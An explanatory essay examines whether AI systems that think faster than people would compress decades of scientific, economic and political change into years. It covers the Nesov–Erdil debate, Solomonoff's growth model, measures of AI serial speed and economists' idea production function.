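# Whether faster AI thinking would speed up history

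## The argument and what it concludes

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that AI systems that think much faster than people would speed up history, fitting several decades of discoveries, and perhaps of economic and political change, into a few calendar years. The idea is at least forty years old. In 2024, Vladimir Nesov commented on the post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* on LessWrong, an internet forum with much discussion of AI and its risks. Nesov wrote that "decades pass in a year" at a serial speedup of 10 to 100 times.

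A researcher who thinks ten times faster than a colleague does ten years of thinking in the colleague's one year, and one who thinks a hundred times faster does a century's worth. Nesov expected the speedup to grow, because AI researchers would use some of their extra time to make AI run faster, perhaps reaching centuries of thought per year on existing hardware. He thought the laws of physics probably allow human-level thought at a million times human speed, but that reaching it would take new hardware and a long project.

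Nesov's claim is about serial speed, which is how quickly one mind or model gets through steps that must follow one another. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token at a time, a token being a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model must finish one before starting the next. Throughput is the work that all copies of a system do together per unit of time. A thousand copies that each write 50 tokens a second have a throughput of 50,000 tokens a second, but no single answer arrives sooner than it would from one copy. Nesov denied that throughput speeds up history in any straightforward way.

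People who argue about these speeds usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude is a hundred times, and six is a million times. Nesov's 10 to 100 times is therefore "one to two orders of magnitude".

### Five premises

To get from fast thinking to fast history, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI thinks faster than people.
2. It does so at the work that produces progress, and not just at easier tasks such as drafting an email.
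3. Faster researchers mean faster research.
4. The other things that research needs, such as experiments, equipment and computing power, do not hold the gain back.
5. Faster research speeds up the economy and public life.

The third and fourth premises are easy to confuse. Premise 3 requires that ten times as much thinking per year produce roughly ten times as many results, even as the remaining problems get harder. Premise 4 concerns the parts of research other than thinking. Even a chemist who planned brilliant experiments instantly would have to wait for the reactions to finish.

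Each premise is also a matter of degree, and most of the disagreement is about how large each effect would be. One commenter in the 2024 thread held that building and testing physical prototypes would keep research thousands of times slower than a millionfold-faster mind could otherwise manage, but still expected 5 to 50 years of research in a single year. That view firmly rejects premise 4 as worded above, yet its estimate is close to Nesov's. If the initial speedup is large enough, most of it can be lost and the conclusion would still astonish most people, but a tenfold speedup leaves much less room for such losses.

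### Where the idea came from

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, published an early version with a mathematical model behind it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines with roughly human problem-solving ability joining the people who make computers cheaper. Write *c* for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial computer scientists. The model has two equations:

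dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

By the first, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. By the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists. Solomonoff set the constant *A* at about 0.17, so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years, as he took it to be doing in 1985. Together the equations give

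dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The squared term makes *c* reach infinity in a finite time, because more researchers make machines cheaper and cheaper machines mean more researchers. This takes about 11 years if each year's spending, at the starting prices, would buy machines equivalent to a tenth of the original research community.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail somewhere before that point, and settled for growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years. He then asked how a scientific community a hundred times larger would affect everyone else. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and digital computers, among other things, and he asked readers to suppose that they had all arrived in a single year.

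Solomonoff reached the same conclusion as Nesov, but by the route Nesov distrusts. In his equations, *c* is the number of scientists, and nothing makes any scientist think faster. The equations also have no term for experiments, and they assume a strong form of premise 3, in which a hundred times as many scientists make progress a hundred times as fast. Solomonoff went further in an afterthought to the paper. He supposed that the parts of one large machine would share their thoughts better than separate people can, so a machine *n* times bigger should do far more than *n* times the science.

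In a 1996 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, made speed the basis of the argument. Computing speed doubles every two years, he reasoned, because researchers put in two years of work. Once the researchers are AIs running on those same computers, the two years become *subjective* years, measured by how much thinking gets done. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

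The economist Robin Hanson objected almost at once on an internet mailing list (Hanson 1996). He argued that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that the doubling would keep to subjective time. Another subscriber replied within hours that smartness was beside the point, because the scenario starts with machines that already match people and from there needs only speed. That is a fair answer to the first objection but not to the second, which concerns the same issue as premises 3 and 4. The two years it takes to develop a better chip would shrink in step with thinking time only if those years were spent thinking.

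Yudkowsky soon stopped treating the argument as a forecast. He described the passage as an illustration of explosive growth and conceded that nothing justified an endless run of doublings, or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities (Yudkowsky, 1998). He also thought it left out the larger effect of AI becoming more intelligent as well as faster.

The philosopher David Chalmers separated those two effects in *The Singularity* (2010). In what he named a "speed explosion", faster machines design still faster ones. In an "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965, more intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Chalmers pointed out that either could happen without the other, though they would work especially well together. He credited the speed explosion to Solomonoff and added in a footnote that Solomonoff also discussed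 a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. Solomonoff's 1985 equations describe the population explosion much more plainly than the speed explosion.

Thorstad, another philosopher, lists Solomonoff, Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as defenders of the "singularity hypothesis", a family of claims about runaway machine intelligence. The argument about history does not require runaway intelligence. If AI researchers thought fifty times faster than people but never improved, and the other premises held, decades' worth of history would still happen in a year.

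Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the most quoted descriptions of a fast mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his definition of a speed superintelligence as a mind that does what a human does, but faster. His simplest example is a brain emulation, a working copy of a particular human brain in software. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. To such a fast mind, a teacup dropped by a friend seems to take hours to reach the carpet. The teacup is as important as the thesis because it shows that the mind's surroundings have not sped up, so any work that depends on them will seem extremely slow to that mind.

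Bostrom had come close to stating the later premises outright some years earlier. In a short essay with the same title as the book, *Superintelligence* (2009), he wrote that human brain power is "arguably" the main factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. If so, removing that limit should speed up nearly everything. However, the essay gives the idea only a single sentence and presents it as plausible.

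Hanson, who had doubted Yudkowsky's arithmetic, later wrote the most detailed account of a society of fast minds. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, brain emulations typically run about a thousand times faster than people, and the economy doubles roughly every month. The world economy of the 2010s took about twenty years to double, so Hanson's economy grows only a couple of hundred times faster than ours, even though its minds think about a thousand times faster.

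Recent writers have continued both parts of the argument, the speed of minds and its consequences. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, and possibly millions or billions. This claim doesn't cover what anyone will build or what it would cost to run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of development into years or months.

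### The exchange between Erdil and Nesov

Nesov made his claim under a post by Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, that criticized a popular argument for premise 1. Erdil had often met people who compared a chip's clock, which ticks about a billion times a second, with a neuron, which fires at most about a hundred times a second, and concluded that AI thinks millions of times faster than people. He calculated how long a chip takes to produce a token and got a speed closer to that of human reading.

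He objected to how people used the comparison between AI and human thinking speeds, though he did not deny that AI can think faster. In the comments, he wrote that they treated "thinking speed" as a single number and inferred large effects from it, such as "accelerating the pace of history". He wrote that the case for such an effect was "not as trivial to make as some people seem to think".

Nesov conceded that speed means little for a task that one side cannot do at all. The relevant comparison is between people and AI at research, and AI speeds up history only once it can make the same kind of progress as people. He thought the models of early 2024 could not. If a larger model could do research on its own, without a long search at every step, he expected it to work 10 to 100 times faster than a person, because models were already that much faster on the tasks they could do.

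So both men thought the argument depended mostly on premise 2, but they still disagreed about which quantity to watch. Erdil preferred throughput, measured by the total arithmetic that AI systems perform. On that view, AI's effect on history should grow with the stock of chips, which factories add to each year. If Nesov is right that serial speed is the quantity to watch, the effect could arrive much more abruptly. A model that already runs fifty times faster than a person contributes little to research while it keeps getting stuck, but a great deal once it stops getting stuck.

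### What "the pace of history" can mean

Neither of them said what he would count as history. Nesov's examples (better software, better theory, engineered cells) were all technical. But the pace of history, meaning how much changes per calendar year, could refer to scientific discovery, economic growth, or political and social events. Premises 1 to 4 support only the claim that discovery would be faster. Whether the economy, politics, and society would also change faster depends on premise 5. There is good reason to examine that premise separately, because in the past the three have often changed at different rates.

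Discovery can advance faster than economic growth. Solomonoff's example was nuclear energy. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in 1938, but Solomonoff wrote that by 1985 the United States had spent enormous sums on weapons and power stations and got relatively little of value in return. That judgment is harsh, and it doesn't fit France, which was by then making most of its electricity in reactors. The two countries had the same physics to work with, but what they got out of it depended on cost, regulation and politics.

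Growth can also speed up without much new discovery at home. China's economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1980, doubling about every seven years, largely by using machines and methods that other countries had already invented. Bostrom opens his 2014 book by noting that history seems to fall into distinct modes of growth, each much faster than the one before. Human neurons did not get faster between the first farms and the first factories, so serial speed did not raise the rate of growth in that period.

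In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu called an intelligence explosion implausible but expected AI eventually to make the economy double in size every year or two. Erdil's scepticism about fast thinking in the 2024 thread therefore doesn't extend to fast growth, which he expects to come from more hardware and from many interdependent innovations across the whole economy. Holden Karnofsky links fast thinking and fast growth more closely in the blog series *The Most Important Century*. He argues that AI that automates science would cause an explosion in productivity, which would lead to a future unfamiliar to anyone now alive.

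Political change has its own pace, separate from that of science or economic growth. Between the summer and the end of 1989, communist parties lost their hold on power in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. No scientific breakthrough triggered this, and the region's economies shrank in the years that followed. In China, by contrast, output grew many times over while the same party stayed in power.

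## What it means for an AI to think faster than a person

People on both sides have judged Premise 1, that AI thinks faster than people, by at least four measures: the clock speed of the chips, the tokens a model writes per second, the time it takes to finish a task, and the total computation it performs. The results differ enormously. AI is some ten million times faster than a person by clock speed, but Erdil argued in 2024 that a leading AI chip was about level with one human brain in total computation.

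### Clock speed

Every processor has a clock, an electrical signal that synchronizes its circuits. The comparison that Erdil criticized divides the clock rate of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, by the firing rate of synapses, the junctions between neurons. If the clock ticks a billion times a second (1 GHz) and a synapse fires 1 to 100 times a second, the chip appears at least ten million times faster. Yudkowsky used this comparison in a 2010 debate with Hanson as one of the main reasons to expect computers to overtake brains once they had the right algorithms, according to the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*.

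The ratio is misleading because a chip does very little in one tick. Erdil gave figures for Nvidia's A100, a GPU introduced in 2020. Reading data from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Language models consist mostly of multiplications of matrices, which are grids of numbers, and even the smallest of these multiplications takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks.

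A brain has a separate physical synapse for every connection, and all of them can work at once. A chip has far fewer multiplying circuits than a model has connections, so it must reuse each one many times. One commenter counted about 564,000 of these circuits on the H100, the A100's successor. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Each circuit would have to do about 310,000 multiplications to use every parameter once.

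The firing rate of a synapse is an equally poor guide to the speed of human thought. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, wrote in *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022) that people take about 250 milliseconds to read one word. A synapse could fire up to 25 times in that interval.

### Tokens per second

Erdil replaced the clock with a calculation of how long a model takes to produce one token. He assumed a model with about 100 layers, each containing at least two matrix multiplications that must happen in order, because each one needs the result of the one before. A multiplication that makes good use of an A100 takes at least 100 microseconds or so. This gives

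100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

or 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks about 28 million times for each token. The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, but that raises only its throughput.

Whether 50 tokens a second is fast depends on the human speed it is compared with. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, and a fast typist manages perhaps one word a second. Steinhardt used a stricter comparison in *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), a forecast of the language models of 2030. He put human thinking at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute, which makes Erdil's model six times as fast as a person. The 380 comes from a psychological study which found that people think in flashes of words, not whole sentences. Expanding those flashes into full sentences raised the rate to about 4,200 words a minute, and by that standard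 50 tokens a second is only about half human speed. Steinhardt preferred 380 because it is close to the speeds at which people read and listen. The multiples of human speed below use his figure, and dividing them by eleven gives the multiples for the higher one.

Many commercial services still run close to Erdil's figure in 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens a second. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, from the same company, lists the Chinese firm DeepSeek's larger current model at 78.1.

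Specialised chips run models much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that uses chips from the American company Cerebras to run GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model as of August, at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reported that Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, ran at a measured 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 23 times the median speed among providers. Cerebras (2026) said its newest machine runs GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller model, at more than 4,400 tokens a second. On Steinhardt's scale, Opus 5 writes about 6 times faster than a person thinks, GPT-5.6 Sol up to 90 times, and GPT-OSS-120B more than 500 times.

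Erdil had presented 50 tokens a second as roughly what the hardware allowed, but he later treated such speeds largely as a commercial choice. In *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), he modelled the trade-off between speed and cost on H100s and found a maximum of 106 tokens a second for GPT-4 and 215 for DeepSeek-V3. Because faster tokens cost more to produce, the speeds that gave customers the best value were lower, at 61 and 116.

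Several assumptions behind the 2024 calculation no longer hold. The 100 microseconds applied only if each chip stayed well used, and a provider willing to waste capacity can split each multiplication among more chips and finish sooner. The calculation also assumed one run through the large model for every token. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run and keeps those that come before the first one it rejects. Erdil found that this can double the speed. Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token and so do less work in each layer. DeepSeek's model, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters.

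The hardware has changed too. GPUs keep a model's parameters in separate memory chips and must repeatedly move them to the processor. Cerebras (2026) describes serving GPT-5.6 Sol on chips each made from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the processing cores. Each wafer holds some of the model's layers and passes only its results to the next wafer. The layers still have to run in order, as in Erdil's calculation, but each one takes much less time.

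### How much faster tokens could come

In 2022, Steinhardt estimated that GPUs alone could go far beyond 50 tokens a second. A cluster of A100s, he calculated, could run Chinchilla, a model with 160 multiplications in sequence, through all its layers in about 0.7 milliseconds, which would be roughly 1,400 tokens a second. He explained in a comment on *How fast can we perform a forward pass* that he studied the question because, if future AI systems do research, it matters how quickly they do it.

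The method runs fewer copies of a model so that each runs faster. To multiply large matrices, a cluster cuts them into blocks and assigns one to each chip. If the blocks and the batch of requests both shrink by a factor of *k* along each side, each chip does *k*³ times less arithmetic but moves only *k*² times less data. Moving data then limits the speed, so the work finishes *k*² times sooner, and the chips are idle most of the time. In effect, *k*³ copies of the model are replaced by one that runs *k*² times faster.

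Steinhardt's central forecast was that a model in 2030 would run at five times human speed. The company that owns it could exchange 125 such copies for one that runs at 125 times human speed. The faster copy would do a fifth as much total work on the same chips, but this does not settle whether it would be worth more than the 125 slower ones.

Erdil's 2025 model explains why providers hadn't done this. After each multiplication the chips must combine their partial results. Each exchange takes some microseconds however little data it involves, and the delay grows with the number of chips. For Llama 3 70B, a model about the size of Chinchilla, a simple version of Erdil's model gives a maximum of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s, and adding more chips would make it slower. Steinhardt had mentioned this delay but left it out of his rule. On GPUs, his trade stops working at speeds far below those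 he had in mind. Wafer-sized chips avoid many of the exchanges, and OpenAI's service has used them to reach 90 times human speed, not far below Steinhardt's 125.

Future hardware might make AI much faster still. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, starts from a demonstration in which a Llama model on Cerebras chips finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. It lists ten ways to cut the time, including chips with one model's parameters permanently wired in, components that compute with light, and programming languages in which a whole program takes only a few tokens. Branwen would not be surprised if all ten together cut the time to 10 milliseconds, which would be 150 times faster. Some of the methods, such as removing layers, could make the model's answers worse. Branwen suggests compensating by running ten copies at once and keeping the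 best answer.

A commenter in the 2024 thread proposed giving every parameter its own circuit, as a brain gives every connection its own synapse. A model the size of GPT-3 would need about 310,000 times the silicon in one H100, and the commenter expected it to run around a million times faster than a brain. Erdil called the idea speculative, since signals take time to cross that much silicon and each layer can start only after the previous one finishes. The commenter conceded that the same silicon would earn more as slower, shared hardware. Manufacturers' actual plans are more modest. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a Cerebras wafer, two generations away, with extra memory stacked on top.

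### Time to finish a task

Generating tokens quickly is no use if the tokens are bad, as they tend to be with small, fast models. Steinhardt's 2023 tests included Pythia, a family of open models. On a single A100 GPU, the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, wrote about 530 tokens a second, while one with 12 billion wrote about 30. Erdil found that, as a rule of thumb, speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast.

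The software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked two OpenAI coding models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. He found that GPT-5.3 Codex took significantly longer than Codex-Spark, which OpenAI rated at 1,000 tokens a second, but drew a much better pelican.

Capable models also tend to write more. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and uses more tokens on harder problems. If it needs 30,000 tokens of reasoning and writes 50 a second, the user waits ten minutes. Many models let the user set the level of effort. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, an ongoing set of tests by an independent firm, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 at its two highest effort settings as the most capable model. GPT-6 Luna at low effort finished tasks fastest, taking 0.6 minutes on average.

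Faster hardware can avoid this trade-off, at least for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol has the same parameters and numerical precision on Cerebras chips as on OpenAI's standard service, so its answers should be just as good. But an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser) must also wait for its tools, so whole tasks speed up less than token generation does. In Cerebras's tests, the model completed GDPval, a set of professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and engineering, 5.6 times faster on Cerebras chips than on the standard service. It was 6.9 times faster on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions that need little besides thinking.

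If the model wrote tokens 14 times faster throughout, everything other than writing tokens must have taken about 12 per cent of the original time on the professional tasks. Even a model that wrote instantly would then have finished them only about nine times faster. These figures are a vendor's measurements of its own product. OpenAI's "up to" 14 times is also a maximum, so the share of time not spent writing tokens could be smaller than 12 per cent.

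Time to finish a task is the most useful of the four measures for an argument about progress, because it reflects the model's mistakes and detours as well as its token speed. But it gives a separate number for every task, so someone still has to decide which tasks matter.

### Total computation

Erdil preferred to measure thinking speed by the amount of arithmetic a system performs. He put the brain at the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as an H100 chip, though the brain needs only 20 watts and the chip draws 700. A leading language model in 2024 used between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token. A brain's worth of computing power could therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, far faster than anyone was running it. Erdil concluded that the models of the day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

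By the same arithmetic, all eight billion people together perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. If the world's AI systems performed orders of magnitude more, Erdil would see a good case for saying that AI thinks faster than humanity.

One commenter objected that this comparison uses two different kinds of quantity. A chip's rating describes the results it delivers, while the figure for the brain is a guess at its internal activity, and some other process might reach the same conclusions with far less arithmetic. For example, Erdil estimates that the brain can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but a person multiplying two large numbers on paper is slower than a pocket calculator. Erdil accepted that differences in software make the comparison hard to interpret, but still thought it more informative than token speed, because a model's abilities depend closely on how much computation goes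 into it.

Like throughput, total computation leaves out how long anyone waits for an answer, so it can't confirm or refute a claim about serial speed.

### Whether AI is always faster once it can do a task

Some participants in the 2024 thread thought that these measurements missed an obvious pattern. One wrote that whenever people have got AI to do a task at all, it has done it "far far faster than humans". This had been true of arithmetic and was becoming true of text and pictures.

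Erdil replied that "far far faster" could mean very different speeds. A computer multiplies whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person, but he estimated that a language model wrote only about twenty times faster than a quick typist. He also thought the claim was close to a tautology, because people don't say that AI can do a task until it does it well in a reasonable time. For example, nobody announced that computers had mastered Go when they played like strong amateurs, although the same programs could in principle have beaten any champion given an absurdly long time per move.

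Erdil's main counterexample was chess in 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue played at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs on ordinary computers were weaker, but Erdil argued that they could have matched the best players with orders of magnitude more time than their opponents. They would then have been as good as a champion but much slower.

One commenter in the thread doubted the chess example because in correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move, extra time had historically helped people more than programs. Another pointed out that correspondence chess gives both players extra time, while Erdil had imagined giving it only to the machine. A program can be slower than a person even if it would lose whenever both had all the time they wanted.

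Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter made a narrower claim that if a system that learns from data reaches human level at a task, it can also do the task significantly faster than a person. That would exclude the chess programs of 1997, which searched through moves by brute force under rules that people had written. Another commenter could not find a version of the claim that was both true and nontrivial. Anything that computers did slowly but well twenty years ago they now do quickly because hardware has improved.

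Erdil accepted one substantive version of the claim that AI thinks faster than people. The computation an AI needs to match the best people at a task often falls steeply over time, so the AI may be much slower than they are for only a short time before it becomes much faster. He attributed this to cheaper computation and better software, not to an inherent advantage in serial speed. The cause hardly matters for the pace of discovery, because a steep enough fall could take AI researchers from uselessly slow to very fast within a few years.

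Current agents show that the slow stage exists. Cerebras says that developers commonly leave agents to work for hours or even days. An agent that takes six hours on a job a skilled programmer would finish in four is slower than the programmer, however quickly it writes. On hardware that completes tasks 5.6 times as fast, the same agent would need just over an hour, making it nearly four times as fast as the programmer. This comparison only makes sense if the agent can do the job.

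### Comparing speeds at the same work

Nesov answered Erdil by proposing to compare speeds only on tasks both sides can do, preferably the hardest of them. By this measure, a calculator is much faster than GPT-4 at arithmetic, and GPT-4 is much faster than a person at writing tasks both can do. We can't infer from either comparison how fast an AI would be at research, which it must be able to do to meet Nesov's condition for speeding up history.

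Nesov himself pointed out that, under this rule, AI systems may be slower than people at hard problems if they reach good answers only through long searches, while remaining much faster at easy ones. Reasoning models are a mild case of this. On Steinhardt's scale, a model writing 50 tokens a second is six times faster than a person thinking, but it is slower than the person if it needs more than six times as many words.

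The systems of 2026 are already 10 to 100 times faster than people, as Nesov expected, if speed is measured only in tokens. Their speed on whole tasks is harder to compare with a person's because the published comparisons rarely include people. Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the same model on other hardware, and Artificial Analysis compares models with each other.

AI models can do the right kind of work in some fields but not others. Steinhardt warned in 2023 against picturing future models as sped-up humans. He preferred "sped-up worker" because he expected them to fail at some things people find easy and excel at others people find hard. He also expected a lack of autonomy to limit them. The models of 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning, and he roughly guessed that those of 2030 would manage several days' worth of human work before they needed correction. Agents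 that run for hours or days suggest he was too cautious, though a long run can still end in failure.

OpenAI says its researchers use the Ultrafast service to search sources, query data and summarise findings. Many used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and the company says they can now begin to fit several rounds into a working day. This speeds up real research, but in OpenAI's account people still examine the results and decide what to try next, so the model meets Nesov's condition for only parts of the job.

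AI systems have now proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, which leaves no human time to compare with theirs. Nesov's rule assigns no speed when only one side can solve a problem, so it can't be used to measure how much faster the AI was than people, even though mathematics has plainly advanced.

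## Faster thinkers compared with more thinkers

Premise 3, that faster researchers mean faster research, is true by definition if enough things get faster. Suppose everything that feeds into research ran ten times faster, including the thinking, the cell cultures, the telescopes, the grant committees and the training of students. Scientists would make the same discoveries in the same order, but a century's worth would take ten years. This would hold even though later problems are harder than earlier ones, because each problem would take a tenth of the time it would otherwise take.

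This rescaling argument is sound only if everything speeds up equally. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider it for history as a whole and point out that technology does not speed up everything equally. They write that accelerating technology alone is like slowing down whatever doesn't accelerate with it. They illustrate this with a century that has all the technological change of 1925 to 2025, but in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI speeds up only thought, so experiments and other physical steps would fall behind in the same way.

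A narrower version of premise 3 still holds. If research consisted only of thinking, as it nearly does in pure mathematics, making the thinkers ten times faster would make the research ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many thinkers would usually achieve less, even though it would provide the same number of hours of thought.

### Work that cannot be shared out

Suppose a proof has twelve steps, each of which takes a mathematician a month and starts from the result of the step before. One mathematician finishes in a year. Ten mathematicians also need a year, because they can't work on different steps at the same time, although nine of them could spend the year on other proofs. One mathematician who thinks ten times faster finishes in about five weeks.

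Computers have the same limit. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) discusses inherently serial problems, in which extra processors running in parallel cannot replace steps done in order. One of its examples is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on the current states of its neighbours. For some of these grids, nobody knows a much faster way to find the state after a million steps than to work through every step.

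More copies of an AI could shorten a chain a little by guessing ahead. If each step has ten plausible results, ten copies can start on the second step immediately, each assuming a different result for the first. The work of nine of them will be wasted. Covering the third step as well takes another hundred copies, and looking six steps ahead takes about a million. The gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies.

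Most research combines steps that must be done in order with work that can be done in parallel. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) tested a small example of this. AI agents looked for better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test. They wrote up each attempt as a paper that agents could consult in later attempts. One automated laboratory, producing 40 papers in sequence, raised the score from 70.2 to 78.2 per cent. Three laboratories that worked at the same time and shared their results reached 79.8 per cent, but produced 120 papers and cost three times as much.

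The parallel laboratories did better early on, reaching 76.2 per cent after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. By the end, though, they had written 80 more papers than the single laboratory but solved only eight more of the 500 problems, and they had sometimes tried overlapping ideas. When the agents could not read earlier papers, progress stalled near 74 per cent after about ten papers, which suggests that much of the improvement came from building on earlier results. The models are old, and clever prompting can improve a weak model only so far, so these figures don't show in general how many extra thinkers would match a given gain in speed.

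In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary companies. The first has as much computing power as a present-day AI laboratory, but fewer researchers and much less time to think. They argue that readers who expect its algorithms to improve far more slowly should expect correspondingly faster improvement at a company with a great many very fast automated researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and judge that AI progress would slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower.

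The comparison is suggestive, but gains and losses need not have symmetrical effects. AI companies have adapted their methods to their current staff and chips, so a sudden cut would hurt them partly by creating a mismatch, and a sudden increase would create one too. Extra thinking could also bring little benefit even if losing the present amount would be a disaster. Having fewer staff also differs from having slower staff. The twelve-step proof would still take a year with a tenth of the staff, as long as someone was working on it, but it would take ten years if the staff thought at a tenth of the speed.

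### The idea production function

Economists express these effects in an idea production function, a formula that turns research inputs into a rate of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard one:

(dA/dt) / A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, so the left-hand side is its growth rate. *S* is the number of researchers or, more generally, the total research effort, and α is a constant. Each exponent represents a kind of diminishing returns.

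The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, because researchers who work at the same time sometimes do the same thing. If λ is ½, progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so ten times as many researchers make 3.2 times the progress and a hundred times as many make ten times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use ¾, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, ten times as many researchers make 5.6 times the progress and a hundred times as many make about 30 times the progress.

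They acknowledge that λ is hard to estimate. They cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent duplication comes from a fall in researchers' average ability, because the most able people go into research first. Copies of an AI would not get worse as their number grew, so λ might be closer to 1 for them.

The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find, meaning that a given effort adds less as technology advances. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the world's effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of progress stayed roughly the same. If λ is ¾, these estimates imply a β of 2.4.

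Steady progress therefore requires a growing workforce. Under the formula, technology grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers rises by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure this improvement as total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

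### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort as the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution. They estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these trends would make AI research effort grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400 per cent, so they describe AI's effort as growing 600 times faster.

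Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a lower estimate of the trend in *From AGI to ASI*. They estimate that better hardware, greater investment and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year, a figure they call conservative.

Even fast-growing AI effort adds little to total research effort while it is a small share of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore start their main calculation at parity, the point when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers. They ask how much total effort would have to grow from there to produce a century of technological progress in ten years.

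Two things have to happen. For progress to become ten times faster immediately, effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/λ), which is about 21.5. To hold that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow ten times faster than its usual 4 per cent, or by 40 per cent a year. Over the decade this comes to

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

so the century in a decade needs about 620 times as much effort by the end. (This number has nothing to do with AI effort growing "600 times faster", which compares two growth rates.) If effort rises smoothly and does not start with a jump, they calculate that it must roughly double each year, which multiplies it by about 1,000.

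Their conservative case easily exceeds this. It assumes that the largest training runs stop growing at parity and that AI does not speed up its own improvement, but that efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles annually. Research effort then grows about fivefold each year, to more than 620 times its starting level within four years and about ten million times after ten. They estimate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

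Returns diminish so steeply that ten million times as much thinking makes progress only about 30 times faster on average. That is still more than the tenfold speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. The argument relies on the enormous assumed growth in effort, and it assumes that λ stays at ¾ even with millions of times more researchers than anyone has studied.

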